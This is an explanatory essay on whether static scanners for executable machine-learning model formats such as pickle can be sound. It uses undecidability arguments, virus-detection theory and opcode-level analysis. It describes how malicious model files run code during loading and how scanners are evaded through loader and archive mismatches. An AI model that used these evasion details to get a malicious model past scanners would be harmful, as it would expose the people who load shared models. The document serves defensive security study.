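# Whether static scanning can ever be sound for executable model formats

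## What does it mean for a scanner to be sound when the model file is a program?

People usually share machine learning models as files. Some of the most common formats contain instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file, so a stranger's model can do more or less what a stranger's program can do to a computer. A static scanner inspects such a file without running it and reports whether it looks dangerous. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, runs several of these scanners on uploaded files. It labels a model "Safe" when none of them finds a problem, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues describe in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

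Readers could take that label as a guarantee, or as something closer to a clean virus scan, which people don't generally treat as proof. Whether it can ever be a guarantee depends on what exactly it would guarantee, and that depends on some peculiarities of the files.

### Why a saved model is more than numbers

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers, its weights. To use them, a program also needs the number of layers in the network, what each layer computes, and which weights go where. Continuing the training also requires the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes a saved model as containing the architecture, the optimizer state, and the learned parameters.

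A model file can contain only the weights, which leaves the recipient to find the code that defines the network. It can also contain everything needed to load a working model with one command, and Digregorio and colleagues call formats that allow this self-contained. These formats are convenient, but they have to support layers and data structures that their designers didn't anticipate. The easiest way to describe how to rebuild an arbitrary object is to list the steps a computer should follow, which amounts to writing a program.

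Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, works this way. A pickle file is a sequence of opcodes, which are simple instructions such as "start an empty list" or "add this number to it". A small interpreter inside Python, called the pickle machine, carries them out in order until the object is complete. Pickle can represent almost any Python object and needs no extra software. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, adopted it.

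Pickle is still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle models in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The gap probably overstates the decline, because the older count includes models from earlier years that people still download, but new models do seem to use pickle much less often.

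Pickle stores only the names of functions and classes. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, none of their code goes into the file, so the machine that loads the file has to supply it. Python's developers did this on purpose, so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects that an earlier version created.

Some objects can't be rebuilt from a copy of their attributes alone, so their class can define a `__reduce__` method. This method returns a callable (any Python function or class that a program can invoke), its arguments, and optionally further items about the object's state. When saving the object, Python writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file. When loading the file, the pickle machine looks up the name, calls whatever it finds with those arguments, and uses the result as the rebuilt object. Kellas and colleagues give a benign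 example in which a class for tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold weights) has a `__reduce__` method that names a function for reading weights from disk and gives the filename as its argument.

A smaller example shows that a function really does run:

```python
import pickle

class Shelf:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (sorted, ([3, 1, 2],))

data = pickle.dumps(Shelf())   # save
pickle.loads(data)             # load: gives [1, 2, 3]
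```

The saved bytes contain the name of Python's sorting function and the list 3, 1, 2, but not the list 1, 2, 3 or the class `Shelf`. Loading them gives back 1, 2, 3, so the sorting must have happened on the loading machine during the load, because the file's author asked for it. Sorting is harmless, but by default the pickle machine will import any function or class named in the file, which is why Python's documentation includes a warning to load only trusted pickle data.

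### Executable and data-only formats

A format is executable if loading a file can run instructions or functions chosen by the file's author. Pickle is the clearest example. Loading a file in a data-only format only reads values into a fixed structure. The usual example is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to hold weights and little else.

Pickle is one of several executable model formats. TorchScript, PyTorch's format for running models outside Python, stores the model in an intermediate representation that a C++ program can load and execute, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). Older whole-model files from Keras, a high-level interface to Google's TensorFlow framework, use the scientific data format HDF5 and can include Lambda layers, which carry arbitrary Python code. The CERT Coordination Center, which reports software vulnerabilities,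 described this danger in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). SavedModel, TensorFlow's native format, stores a graph of operations along with the weights. According to TensorFlow's security policy, users should assume that loading an untrusted graph effectively executes arbitrary code.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* describes SavedModel as inherently more secure than pickle because it separates the model's structure from its execution and does not directly run arbitrary Python. This is consistent with the policy's warning. A SavedModel file cannot call arbitrary Python functions by name, but its author chooses which TensorFlow operations run, and those operations are powerful enough to do damage.

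The case also shows that the way a format looks on disk is a poor guide, because what matters is what the loader does with the contents. Digregorio and colleagues sort formats into code-based ones, which store code objects, and data-based ones, which describe the model declaratively. They class SavedModel as data-based, yet it permits arbitrary code execution by design. They found a similar problem in newer Keras files and in Skops, a format for the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text notation for data, and both had loaders that processed the JSON in a way that made it behave like code.

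Even plain values can be harmful in some programs. TensorFlow's policy mentions code that builds a file path from a string in a saved checkpoint, which lets whoever wrote the checkpoint influence which file the program touches. But this danger comes from the program's own code, so someone can find it by reading the program, which is a more ordinary kind of security review than judging every file that arrives.

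### Two treacherous words

"Sound" is a standard term in program analysis, the study of what programs can do. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) uses it for an analysis that over-approximates, meaning that it covers every execution the program could have, and possibly some it could not, in order to prove that no error occurs.

A model file scanner is sound if it never marks a harmful file as safe, which would be a false negative. It is complete if it never rejects a harmless file, which would be a false positive. PickleScan, the pickle scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 benign models in a test by Qin and colleagues, so it is far from complete.

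Other fields use "sound" and "complete" differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. Smaragdakis (2016), introducing a talk, pointed out that a "sound" static analysis typically means one that catches all bugs, whereas a "sound" dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs, typically means one that warns only of true bugs. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) follows the bug-hunting convention, in which a sound tool reports only genuine bugs and a complete one will eventually report any given bug. A vendor who advertised a "sound" scanner in that sense would be promising no false alarms, but the scanner could still miss attacks.

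The conventions agree that a tool is sound if everything it reports is true, but they differ on which reports count. For a bug finder, the report that counts is that a bug exists, and for a scanner that labels files as safe, it is that a file is safe.

### What a verdict depends on

"This file is safe" is still not quite a claim that could be true or false, because a file sitting on a disk does nothing. Something has to load it, somewhere. Write S for the scanner, f for the file, L for the loader and E for the environment, meaning the Python version, the installed packages and the current program state on the loading machine. Write Harm for the set of behaviours that the user wants to rule out. Then S is sound, relative to L, to a stated set of environments and to Harm, if the following holds for every file f:

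> S(f) = safe ⟹ no loading of f by L, in any E from the stated set, produces a behaviour in Harm.

Completeness is the converse: whenever no such loading produces a behaviour in Harm, S(f) = safe. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verifying and synthesising systems, has a soundness definition of the same shape, in which a verifier may answer "yes" only if the system, running together with its environment, satisfies the property in question. (Its completeness is another matter. It requires a "no" whenever the property fails, which for a tool that always answers yes or no is just soundness over again.)

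DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, missed none of the 92 malicious models in their benchmark. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that DITTO is sound. A sound scanner must miss no malicious file, including files that nobody has written yet, such as those an attacker writes after studying the scanner.

Under this definition, soundness becomes a stronger guarantee, and harder to achieve, as the set of environments or the set Harm grows. A scanner that is sound for every version of Python is sound for the one on a particular laptop, but the reverse need not hold. Much of the disagreement about scanning is over how large these sets should be.

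The file f is an exact string of bytes, and the verdict no longer applies if any byte changes. Python's documentation suggests signing pickle data so that the recipient can detect tampering. It is less obvious which bytes matter, because a PyTorch model is typically an archive containing one or more pickle programs, and the pickle machine ignores anything after the end of the program it is reading. If the scanner and the loader locate the pickle programs differently, the scanner may give a correct verdict on bytes that never run. Qin and colleagues describe such mismatches as a known way to evade existing scanners.

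The same bytes can be harmful under one loader and harmless under another. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, accepts only a short list of names, so it would refuse even the sorting example above. The result can also depend on the loader's version. According to the CERT Coordination Center, Keras began rejecting Lambda layers by default in version 2.13, but only in files of the new format.

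L also has to mean the software as it actually is, bugs included, because a proof about the loader its developers intended would not cover bugs in the actual code. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6 described weights-only loading as "secure to our knowledge". In January 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory in that mode.

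A pickle file's behavior depends on the environment in which it is loaded, because the file names functions without containing them. If a file names a function from a data-handling package, it may run different code on a machine with last year's version than on one with this year's, and it will produce an error on a machine without the package. Digregorio and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence the victim's environment, which seems reasonable for a file downloaded from a public site, but the attacker can still guess what most people have installed. A scanner on a public site must also assume a likely environment, or else give a verdict that holds for every machine in a stated range.

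### What counts as harm

Harm is the hardest of the four to define. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal definition. It takes all the actions by which a running program interacts with its host machine, such as reading a file, opening a network connection or starting another process, and divides them into those that are expected in a given context and those that are unexpected. For example, a text editor is expected to write to the document its user has open, but not to the system's password file. Malicious actions are the unexpected actions "whose goal is to harm the system".

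The mention of a goal is a problem for a scanner, since nothing in the file records one. In the same paper, Digregorio and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every unexpected action as suspect. This would be hopeless for software in general, because programs differ so much in what they legitimately do, but loading a model is more routine. They studied five combinations of framework and phase, such as loading a PyTorch model or making predictions with a Keras one, and listed between 4 and 21 expected actions for each. Defining Harm as every action not on the list is at least precise. However, their tool observes these actions as they happen, while a static scanner would have to predict them from the bytes.

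"Opens a file" is too crude a criterion for Harm, because whether opening a file is harmful depends on which file it is. Python's documentation includes, as an example of good practice, a text-file reader class whose saved objects reopen their file when loaded.

Under all of these definitions, harm means unwanted actions by code, not bad predictions by the model. Someone can train a network to misclassify particular images, or to behave normally until a certain phrase appears. That fault is in the weights, so even the safest data-only format preserves it, just as pickle does. A scanner could pass such a model and still be sound under these definitions.

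The boundary is not perfectly clear. *Never a dill moment*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, observes that code in a pickle file could alter the model's weights while it loads, depending on the time of day or the name of the machine. The damage from this code would show up only in the model's predictions. If Harm covers only contact with the host machine, it may exclude a change made purely in memory, so anyone who cares about this case has to add it to the definition.

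The formula covers only loading, but Digregorio and colleagues point to attacks that wait until the model makes its first prediction. A "safe" verdict about loading does not rule out those attacks, although users probably expect it to. The CERT Coordination Center note suggests that many people assume a third-party model will compute predictions and have no other effect, before or after loading.

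### Soundness is easy on its own

A scanner that rejects every file is sound but worthless. It never calls an unsafe file safe, whatever the loader, environment or definition of harm. Fickling, Trail of Bits' own analysis tool for pickle files, came close to this. In the version that Trail of Bits presented, it warned that a file "may still be unsafe" even when it found nothing suspicious. That warning is sensible, but it leaves the user without a verdict.

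A scanner could accept pickle files that import no functions or classes and contain only plain numbers, strings and lists, and reject all others. Barring bugs in the loader, this scanner would be sound, but it would reject practically every PyTorch model, because rebuilding a tensor requires a function call.

The interesting question is therefore whether a sound scanner can also be useful and general. A scanner is useful if it accepts most of the harmless models people exchange, and general if it works for the whole format rather than just for one library's files on one known machine. Any two of these three properties look attainable together. For example, tools that look for known dangerous functions are fairly useful and fairly general, but they are not sound because they miss some harmful models.

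Experience with ordinary programs suggests that getting all three is hard. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, reports no known realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoids making unsound choices on purpose. Tool builders generally know how to handle the difficult language features soundly, but they choose not to because the analysis would become too slow or too imprecise to be useful. The manifesto adds that many users can tolerate this unsoundness, including in security analysis.

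That last claim seems doubtful for model files, because an attacker will look for the blind spots that an ordinary programmer only hits by accident. But the manifesto is about large programs in full programming languages, and a pickle file is much simpler until it calls a function. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, and people who work on model security have drawn quite different conclusions.

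Some argue that scanning is hopeless in principle because a pickle file can call anything in Python, so judging the file would require judging arbitrary programs. Trail of Bits wrote that there is no guaranteed way to load untrusted pickle files safely. TensorFlow's policy states that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models" and recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

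Others think that restricted scanning is enough. Real models use a fairly narrow set of functions, and a scanner that follows what a file does with them can separate ordinary files from suspicious ones well enough to be useful. Qin and colleagues report no misses and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. They present their scanner as support for human auditors, which is a more modest aim than a guarantee.

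Some people want to abandon executable formats. They argue that weights are numbers, so a format that can only hold numbers removes the need to judge programs. Trail of Bits called avoiding pickle altogether the ideal solution. Hugging Face gives the same advice on its *Pickle Scanning* page but concedes that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon". Digregorio and colleagues object that users still need code that defines the network, so whoever loads bare weights may end up trusting a stranger's program anyway.

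## What does undecidability rule out, and what does it leave possible?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The theorem applies to pickle files, but it only rules out a scanner that is right about every file. It leaves room for a sound scanner, which must catch every harmful file but may wrongly flag a great many harmless ones. People who argue that scanning model files is hopeless in principle usually rely on this theorem. For example, Ravia (2025), who heads a security research group that has developed a rival method, argues in *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed* that static analysis of model files is infeasible because static code analysis generalizes Turing's problem.

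### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs clearly halt, and some clearly run forever, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program as input and always reports correctly whether that input program halts.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans considers two natural ways to decide whether a program will finish. The first is to run it. If it finishes, the answer is yes, but a program still running after a million steps might finish at step 1,000,001. The second is to check whether the program's complete state (every value in memory, plus its place in the instructions) ever repeats, which would mean it will run forever. But some programs run forever without repeating a state, for example by writing one more zero into memory at every step.

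Turing's proof deals with all possible attempts at once. Suppose somebody has written a program HALTS that solves the problem. Then somebody else can write this one:

```
CONTRARY:
    if HALTS(CONTRARY) returns "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If HALTS returns "halts" for CONTRARY, then CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS returns "runs forever", CONTRARY stops. Either answer is wrong, so HALTS can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if, as here, no program answers every case correctly.

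Henry Gordon Rice later showed that the halting problem is one of many undecidable questions about programs. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, states that Rice's theorem covers every question of the form "does the function computed by this program have property X?", provided at least one computable function has X and at least one lacks it. One such question is whether a program correctly computes squares. The theorem does not cover whether the program's text contains the word "square", because that depends on how the program is written, and a simple search can answer it.

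### From halting to harm

Rice's theorem, which people tend to cite against scanners, doesn't quite apply to harm. It concerns semantic properties, which *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) defines as properties that two programs computing the same function either both have or both lack. Harm is not a semantic property in this sense, because two programs can compute the same function, such as squaring a number, while only one of them also deletes the user's photographs.

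Counting everything a program does to its machine as part of its output can repair this, but a direct argument is shorter and has explicit assumptions. Evans gives this argument for viruses, and it applies to model files with little change.

Fix one loader and one environment, and suppose that a perfect scanner S exists, which always finishes, labels every harmless file "safe" and labels every other file "harmful". Now take any program P. Write a model file, f_P, that makes the loading machine do two things in order:

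1. simulate P until it halts;
2. perform some forbidden act, meaning any act in Harm.

If P halts, loading the file gets as far as the forbidden act. If P runs forever, it never does. In symbols:

> f_P is harmful ⟺ P halts.

We could then find out whether P halts by writing f_P and running S on it. Writing the file is mechanical and always finishes, and nobody has to load it. S would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so S doesn't exist.

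The file has to simulate P rather than run it directly, because P might perform the forbidden act itself and then run forever. f_P would then be harmful even though P never halts, and the equivalence between harm and halting would fail. Evans prevents this by redirecting anything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system. A simulation in which P can change only its own simulated memory also works.

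The argument applies even if the scanner has to give perfect verdicts for only a single laptop and Harm is narrowed to one very specific behavior, as long as some file can cause that behavior.

The proof needs a file that can make the loading machine run an arbitrary program. Pickle files can do this with Python's default loader. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) states that attackers who control a file's opcodes can invoke arbitrary code during loading. Because a pickle file only names functions, it has to carry the simulation of P as data and name a callable that accepts a program as data and runs it. Python has such callables, but if a loader refused all of them, along with everything that leads to them, nobody could write f_P for an arbitrary P, and this proof would not apply to the remaining files. Those files might still be hard to judge, but showing that would take a separate argument.

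### Which requirement to give up

A scanner could reject f_P for every P without contradicting the proof. It would be wrong whenever P runs forever, because f_P is then harmless. But these errors are all false positives, which soundness allows.

Undecidability rules out a scanner that is sound, complete, guaranteed to finish, and able to handle every file in the format. A scanner can have any three of these properties, with a small caveat when the one it lacks is the guarantee of finishing.

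Giving up soundness is easy, and most deployed scanners have done so. A scanner that labeled everything safe would never raise a false alarm. Practical scanners are much better, but they also tend to miss malicious models rather than raise false alarms. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, the model scanners raised only 16 false alarms but let some malicious models through, while the restricted loaders let none through.

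A scanner without completeness rejects any file it can't verify as safe. Valmari describes the same idea for the halting problem as a three-way tester, a program that returns "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and is always right when it returns "yes" or "no". A file scanner of this kind is sound as long as it treats "I don't know" as a rejection.

A scanner that need not finish could simulate the loading process step by step on a model of the target machine. It would report "harmful" if the forbidden act occurs and "safe" if loading ends without it, and both verdicts would always be right. But if loading runs forever without the forbidden act occurring, the scanner never returns a verdict.

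This scanner never rejects a harmless file, which is what people usually mean by completeness. The strict definition requires it to return "safe" for every harmless file, which no sound scanner can do, even with unlimited time. If one could, it could run alongside the simulation. The simulation would eventually detect every harmful file and the scanner would eventually return "safe" for every harmless one, so together they would form the perfect scanner that undecidability rules out. In practice, users set a time limit, and if reaching it counts as a rejection, the scanner is incomplete by either definition.

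Running the file in a sandbox doesn't get around these limits. Ravia recommends it, and disguising the code doesn't help an attacker if the tool only watches what the code does. But a run shows only what happened that time. ModelShield, the runtime detector in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), raised no false alarms on 252 benign files but missed 37 of the 84 that the benchmark labels malicious, mostly because nothing malicious happened during monitoring.

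Finally, a scanner can give up generality and judge only files from a restricted class. That class has to exclude f_P, or at least most versions of it, by limiting what a file can make the machine do. Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, observed in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no virus can spread in a system whose only function is to display a file, because nothing can modify a file. He thought such a system might suit mail, but certainly not software development. For systems in between, whether infection is possible depends on the functions the system permits.

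### Erring on the safe side

A scanner that rejects every file it cannot prove safe would be useless if it could never prove any file safe. The standard method for proving more files safe without losing soundness is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s. The analyzer works through a program using rough descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Each description has to cover every value that could occur at that point in the program.

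A simple version tracks only signs, so every number is "positive", "negative", "zero" or "unknown". A positive number times a negative number is always negative, but their sum can be positive, negative or zero. For example, 5 − 3 is positive and 3 − 5 is negative, so the result of the addition has to be "unknown".

Suppose the forbidden act is dividing by zero, and consider this program, where whole numbers can grow without limit:

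```
x = 1
repeat until (some condition):
    x = 2 * x
y = 10 / x
```

The condition can be anything, even one that nobody knows will ever come true. The analyzer starts by describing x as "positive". Twice a positive number is positive, so one pass through the loop leaves this description unchanged, and further passes can't change it. The analyzer therefore stops and concludes that the last line divides by a positive number. It has proved that this program never divides by zero, even though it hasn't found out whether the program halts.

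If the last line is `y = 10 / (x + 1 - x)`, the analyzer rejects a harmless program. The divisor is always 1, but the analyzer treats x + 1 as "positive", and a positive minus a positive is "unknown", so it can't exclude zero. A more refined analysis, such as one that tracks how variables relate to each other, would get this case right but take longer. By Turing's theorem, any analysis that is sound, general and sure to finish will still produce some false positives.

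When applied to f_P, this kind of analysis finds the forbidden act after the simulation of P, assumes that the machine may reach it, and rejects the file without determining whether the simulation ever finishes. For model files, the rough description could be just a list of the callables that a file can invoke. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes an allowlist of imports that works on this principle.

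Cohen studied systems that tracked how information flowed between users, and was wary of conservative estimates because they tended to make those systems less and less usable until nobody could share anything. That worry seems weaker for model files. Mistakes accumulate in a flow-tracking system because a cautious mark on one file passes to everything that file influences, but wrongly rejecting one model doesn't change the verdict on the next.

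### The antivirus forerunners

The same problem arose earlier with computer viruses. By Cohen's definition, a virus is a program that can alter other programs so that each of them carries a copy of the virus, which may differ from the original. The proof that perfect virus detection is impossible appears in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, and again in the 1987 paper. It uses Turing's argument. Given any proposed detector D, consider a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D reports that it is not a virus. D's report about this program is wrong either way.

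Unlike f_P, Cohen's program contains a copy of the detector it defeats. This makes it a little closer to how attackers behave, since they can often get the scanner and test their work against it. Cohen added that for any particular virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that gets past it. He expected viruses and detectors to coexist in a shifting balance.

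*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) qualifies the remark about particular viruses by describing a single virus that no algorithm can detect without error, even when the analyst has a copy and understands it completely. Chess and White define a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. Every copy of their virus contains a slot that can hold any program. For any proposed detector, there is a possible copy that holds the detector in its slot, runs it on itself, and spreads only if the detector does not flag it. If the detector flags this copy, the copy does nothing and the alarm is false; otherwise, the detector has missed a live virus.

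Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but that virus can differ from one detector to the next. Chess and White proved the stronger result that there is a single virus every detector gets wrong. This holds even if a detector is allowed to confuse that virus with other viruses, as long as it never flags an uninfected program.

That last condition matters because anyone willing to flag every program with this general structure, including the slot, will catch every copy. Chess and White acknowledge that no user would complain about an alarm on a program so closely related to a working virus. They called their title "deliberately somewhat provocative" and thought their result would have little immediate practical impact. They saw Cohen's theorem as useful mainly for dismissing, without detailed study, any product that claims to detect all possible viruses correctly.

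Spinellis (2003) considered a more realistic case, in which antivirus software looks for known viruses of limited length on a known kind of machine. Detection is decidable under those restrictions, but Spinellis proved that reliably detecting viruses that mutate is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would yield a fast method for all of them.

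The proof uses satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true. For example, "(a or b) and not a" is true when a is false and b is true. The number of combinations to check doubles with each added variable. Spinellis's virus contains such a formula and a counter. Each new generation tries the next combination and records whether any has worked so far. A detector is then given a program marked as a late generation in which some combination has worked, and must determine whether that program could descend from the original virus. It could only if the formula has a solution, so a fast and perfect detector would also solve satisfiability fast.

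Detection is again easy if false positives are acceptable. A detector can flag every program of this general shape, whether or not its formula has a solution, in time proportional to the length of the file. Spinellis expected users to accept such a detector as good enough.

Ravia's argument has the same problem. Ravia calls static code analysis "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. That is true of exact analysis, which is in fact undecidable. But a scanner that may reject harmless files isn't attempting exact analysis, so this doesn't mean it has to be either slow or unsound. Ravia complains more convincingly that cruder scanners miss things and stricter ones reject good models, but those complaints are about particular trade-offs, which theorems about halting can't settle.

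Researchers have since proved similar results for other tasks. In a review of the field, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behavior that occurs only after a specific trigger. A model file that causes damage only on a certain date would behave this way.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states. If it runs without outside interference for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state, and so it will never stop. Checking for repetition, which fails for Turing's idealized machines, therefore works for real ones under this condition, and their halting problem is, strictly speaking, decidable.

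This objection is correct but helps very little. Evans considers a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits. It has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the known universe has about 80 digits. Analyzing such a machine is possible in principle but would not finish before the end of the universe, and the machines that load neural networks have millions of times more memory.

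A more practical approach is to lower the limit and check only whether a file does harm within, for example, the first minute of loading, which a scanner can determine by simulating that minute. But an attacker can delay the harm for two minutes, and raising the limit to cover any plausible delay makes the simulation correspondingly longer for every file. Spinellis's result suggests that no clever method will reliably shorten the simulation, at least for exact answers. A conservative scanner doesn't depend on computers being finite, because it doesn't compute how long the program runs.

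### Are the hard cases rare?

A better objection is that the proofs rely on contrived programs that call the detector that is judging them or simulate arbitrary computations. Perhaps nearly all programs are easy to judge, and a scanner could be right about all but a few unusual ones.

A theorem by Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) appears to support this. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one common kind of Turing machine, a quick method correctly determines whether a program halts for almost all programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. As the number of rules grows, the share of programs the method gets right approaches 100%.

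The reason is disappointing. In their version, the head starts at the left end of the tape, and if it runs off that end, the computation stops but doesn't count as having halted. A randomly chosen program moves the head left or right roughly at random, so the head almost always runs off the tape before the program does anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov say they find this dependence unsatisfactory. They mention a similar effect in ordinary programming. If every text with a syntax error counted as a program that does nothing, almost every C++ program would do nothing.

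Valmari calls such a case "an anomaly stealing the result", and shows that the opposite holds in other models of computation. In a language whose programs can end in a block of densely packed raw data that they can read, there is a fixed fraction such that every three-way tester fails on at least that fraction of all programs up to a given length, once that length is great enough. Everyday programming languages don't pack data densely enough for this proof, so it isn't clear what the fraction would be for them. Whether a claim about "almost all programs" is true seems to depend heavily on how one counts them.

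Valmari also argues that adding special cases can never fully repair a tester. By Turing's proof, every tester fails on some program. Someone can improve the tester slightly by adding the correct answer for that program, much as a maintainer adds a new attack to a list of known ones. But Turing's proof applies to the new tester too, so it fails on another program, and so on forever. Every tester therefore has infinitely many hard cases, although no single case is hard for all testers.

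For security, though, the frequency of hard cases among all programs hardly matters, because attackers choose which files to upload. If one file in a billion gets past the scanner and an attacker can find it, the attacker will upload that file. Cohen made the same point about detectors that raise an alarm when suspicious activity passes some threshold, since an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

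Harmless files are different because the people who make them aren't searching for cases the scanner gets wrong. They trained a network and saved it with whatever their library provides. False positives therefore matter when they affect ordinary files, and it is acceptable for a scanner to flag harmless files that almost never occur. Chess and White noted that antivirus programs would raise false alarms on an enormous number of objects that have never been on anyone's computer and never will be, and that nobody minds.

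So a sound scanner can reject f_P for every program P and block practically no legitimate models, since nobody distributes models that way. The legitimate models it does block are ordinary ones that call functions it can't verify as safe. How many of those there are depends on pickle and the libraries around it, and Turing's theorem doesn't determine the number.

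## Does the difficulty lie in pickle's instructions or in the functions they call?

The difficulty lies almost entirely in the functions pickle calls. Pickle's opcodes can't repeat, branch or do arithmetic, so a tool can work out which opcodes will run, and in what order, without loading the file. The proof that no perfect scanner exists relies on a file that can run any program, and a pickle file can do so only by calling functions outside the pickle machine.

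### How the pickle machine runs

The pickle machine has 68 opcodes and keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. Opcodes add and remove objects at the top of the stack. The memo holds objects for reuse in numbered slots. For example, if a list contains the same inner list twice, the machine builds the inner list once, stores it in the memo and fetches it from there the second time. The two entries are still one object after loading, so a change to one also shows up in the other.

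Pickle's machine runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The result is whatever object is then on top of the stack. Trail of Bits noted that the machine has no conditionals, loops or arithmetic, and that it keeps the opcodes separate from the memory they write to, so a file can't rewrite its own instructions as it loads.

Without the functions it calls, pickle's virtual machine is much weaker than a programming language. A file with a thousand opcodes takes at most a thousand steps, so the halting problem for pickle files is trivial as long as every function they call returns.

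A tool can also list the opcodes in a single pass, in time proportional to the length of the file. Each opcode is one byte, and any data that follows it has a fixed length, ends at a line break or starts with a number giving its length, so the tool can always find the next opcode. The loader runs the opcodes in the order they are listed, though it can stop early if a function raises an error or never returns. Only a file that calls a function that can tamper with the loader could change that order, and a sound scanner would have to reject such a file anyway.

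In practice, finding the first opcode can be harder than following the rest. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* lists eight formats that people call PyTorch files and explains that a single file can be valid in more than one of them. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files packaged so that a scanner and a machine learning framework look for the pickle program in different places. None of the scanners could scan any of the files. DITTO avoids the problem by letting the framework's own loader unpack the file and taking over just before the pickle machine would start. These failures are engineering faults, and Turing's theorem doesn't prevent programmers from fixing them.

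### One file, opcode by opcode

An OrderedDict is a standard Python dictionary that tracks the order of its entries. Saving one that maps "a" to 1, in version 2 of the pickle format, produces a 45-byte file with eleven opcodes. The table shows the stack after each opcode, with the top on the right.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes the format version | empty |
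| GLOBAL "collections OrderedDict" | Imports the class by name | the class OrderedDict |
| BINPUT 0 | Copies the top object into memo slot 0 | the class OrderedDict |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | the class OrderedDict, |
| REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | an empty OrderedDict |
| BINPUT 1 | Copies the top object into memo slot 1 | an empty OrderedDict |
| BINUNICODE "a" | Adds the text "a" | an empty OrderedDict, "a" |
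| BINPUT 2 | Copies the top object into memo slot 2 | an empty OrderedDict, "a" |
| BININT1 1 | Adds the number 1 | an empty OrderedDict, "a", 1 |
| SETITEM | Stores 1 under "a" | an OrderedDict with a = 1 |
| STOP | Removes the top object and returns it | empty |

Python stores the three objects in the memo in case a later part of the file refers to them again, but nothing ever fetches them.

Eight of these eleven opcodes only note a version number or move objects around, so their effects are clear from the file alone, but the effects of GLOBAL, REDUCE and SETITEM are not. The table has "an empty OrderedDict" after REDUCE because Python programmers know what calling that class does, while the file contains only the class's name. A tool without that knowledge could write only "whatever OrderedDict returns" and would have to carry that phrase through every later row.

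### Three ways out of the machine

Qin and colleagues class 16 of pickle's 68 opcodes as security-sensitive and sort their effects into import, invocation and alteration. For each kind of effect, a tool that reads only the file cannot determine some things exactly.

An import opcode names a module and something inside it, such as a class or function. If the program hasn't loaded that module yet, Python loads it by running its code from top to bottom. Most modules only define things, but a module can do anything a program can. For example, Python comes with a module called `this` that prints a short poem when a program first imports it. Loading a pickle file that names anything in `this` prints the poem, even if the file never calls a function, unless the program has already imported `this`. The tool can usually read the module's name, but the file doesn't show what code the module contains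 or whether that code will run. Trail of Bits concluded that importing is dangerous by itself.

Among the invocation opcodes, REDUCE takes a callable and its arguments off the stack and replaces them with the return value. NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class, and BUILD restores an object's saved state, using the class's own `__setstate__` method if it has one. A call's return value may depend on the clock, on files on the loading machine or on the version of a package. Later opcodes can use that value as an argument, modify it, or call it if it is a function. If a tool can't determine one result, it may therefore be unable to identify the function that a later opcode calls.

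The same uncertainty can affect imports. The older import opcode, GLOBAL, has the name written directly after it in the file, as in the table. Its successor, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the name from the stack. Usually the file has just pushed the name there as plain text, which any tool can read. But the machine accepts any text on the stack, including text that an earlier call returned.

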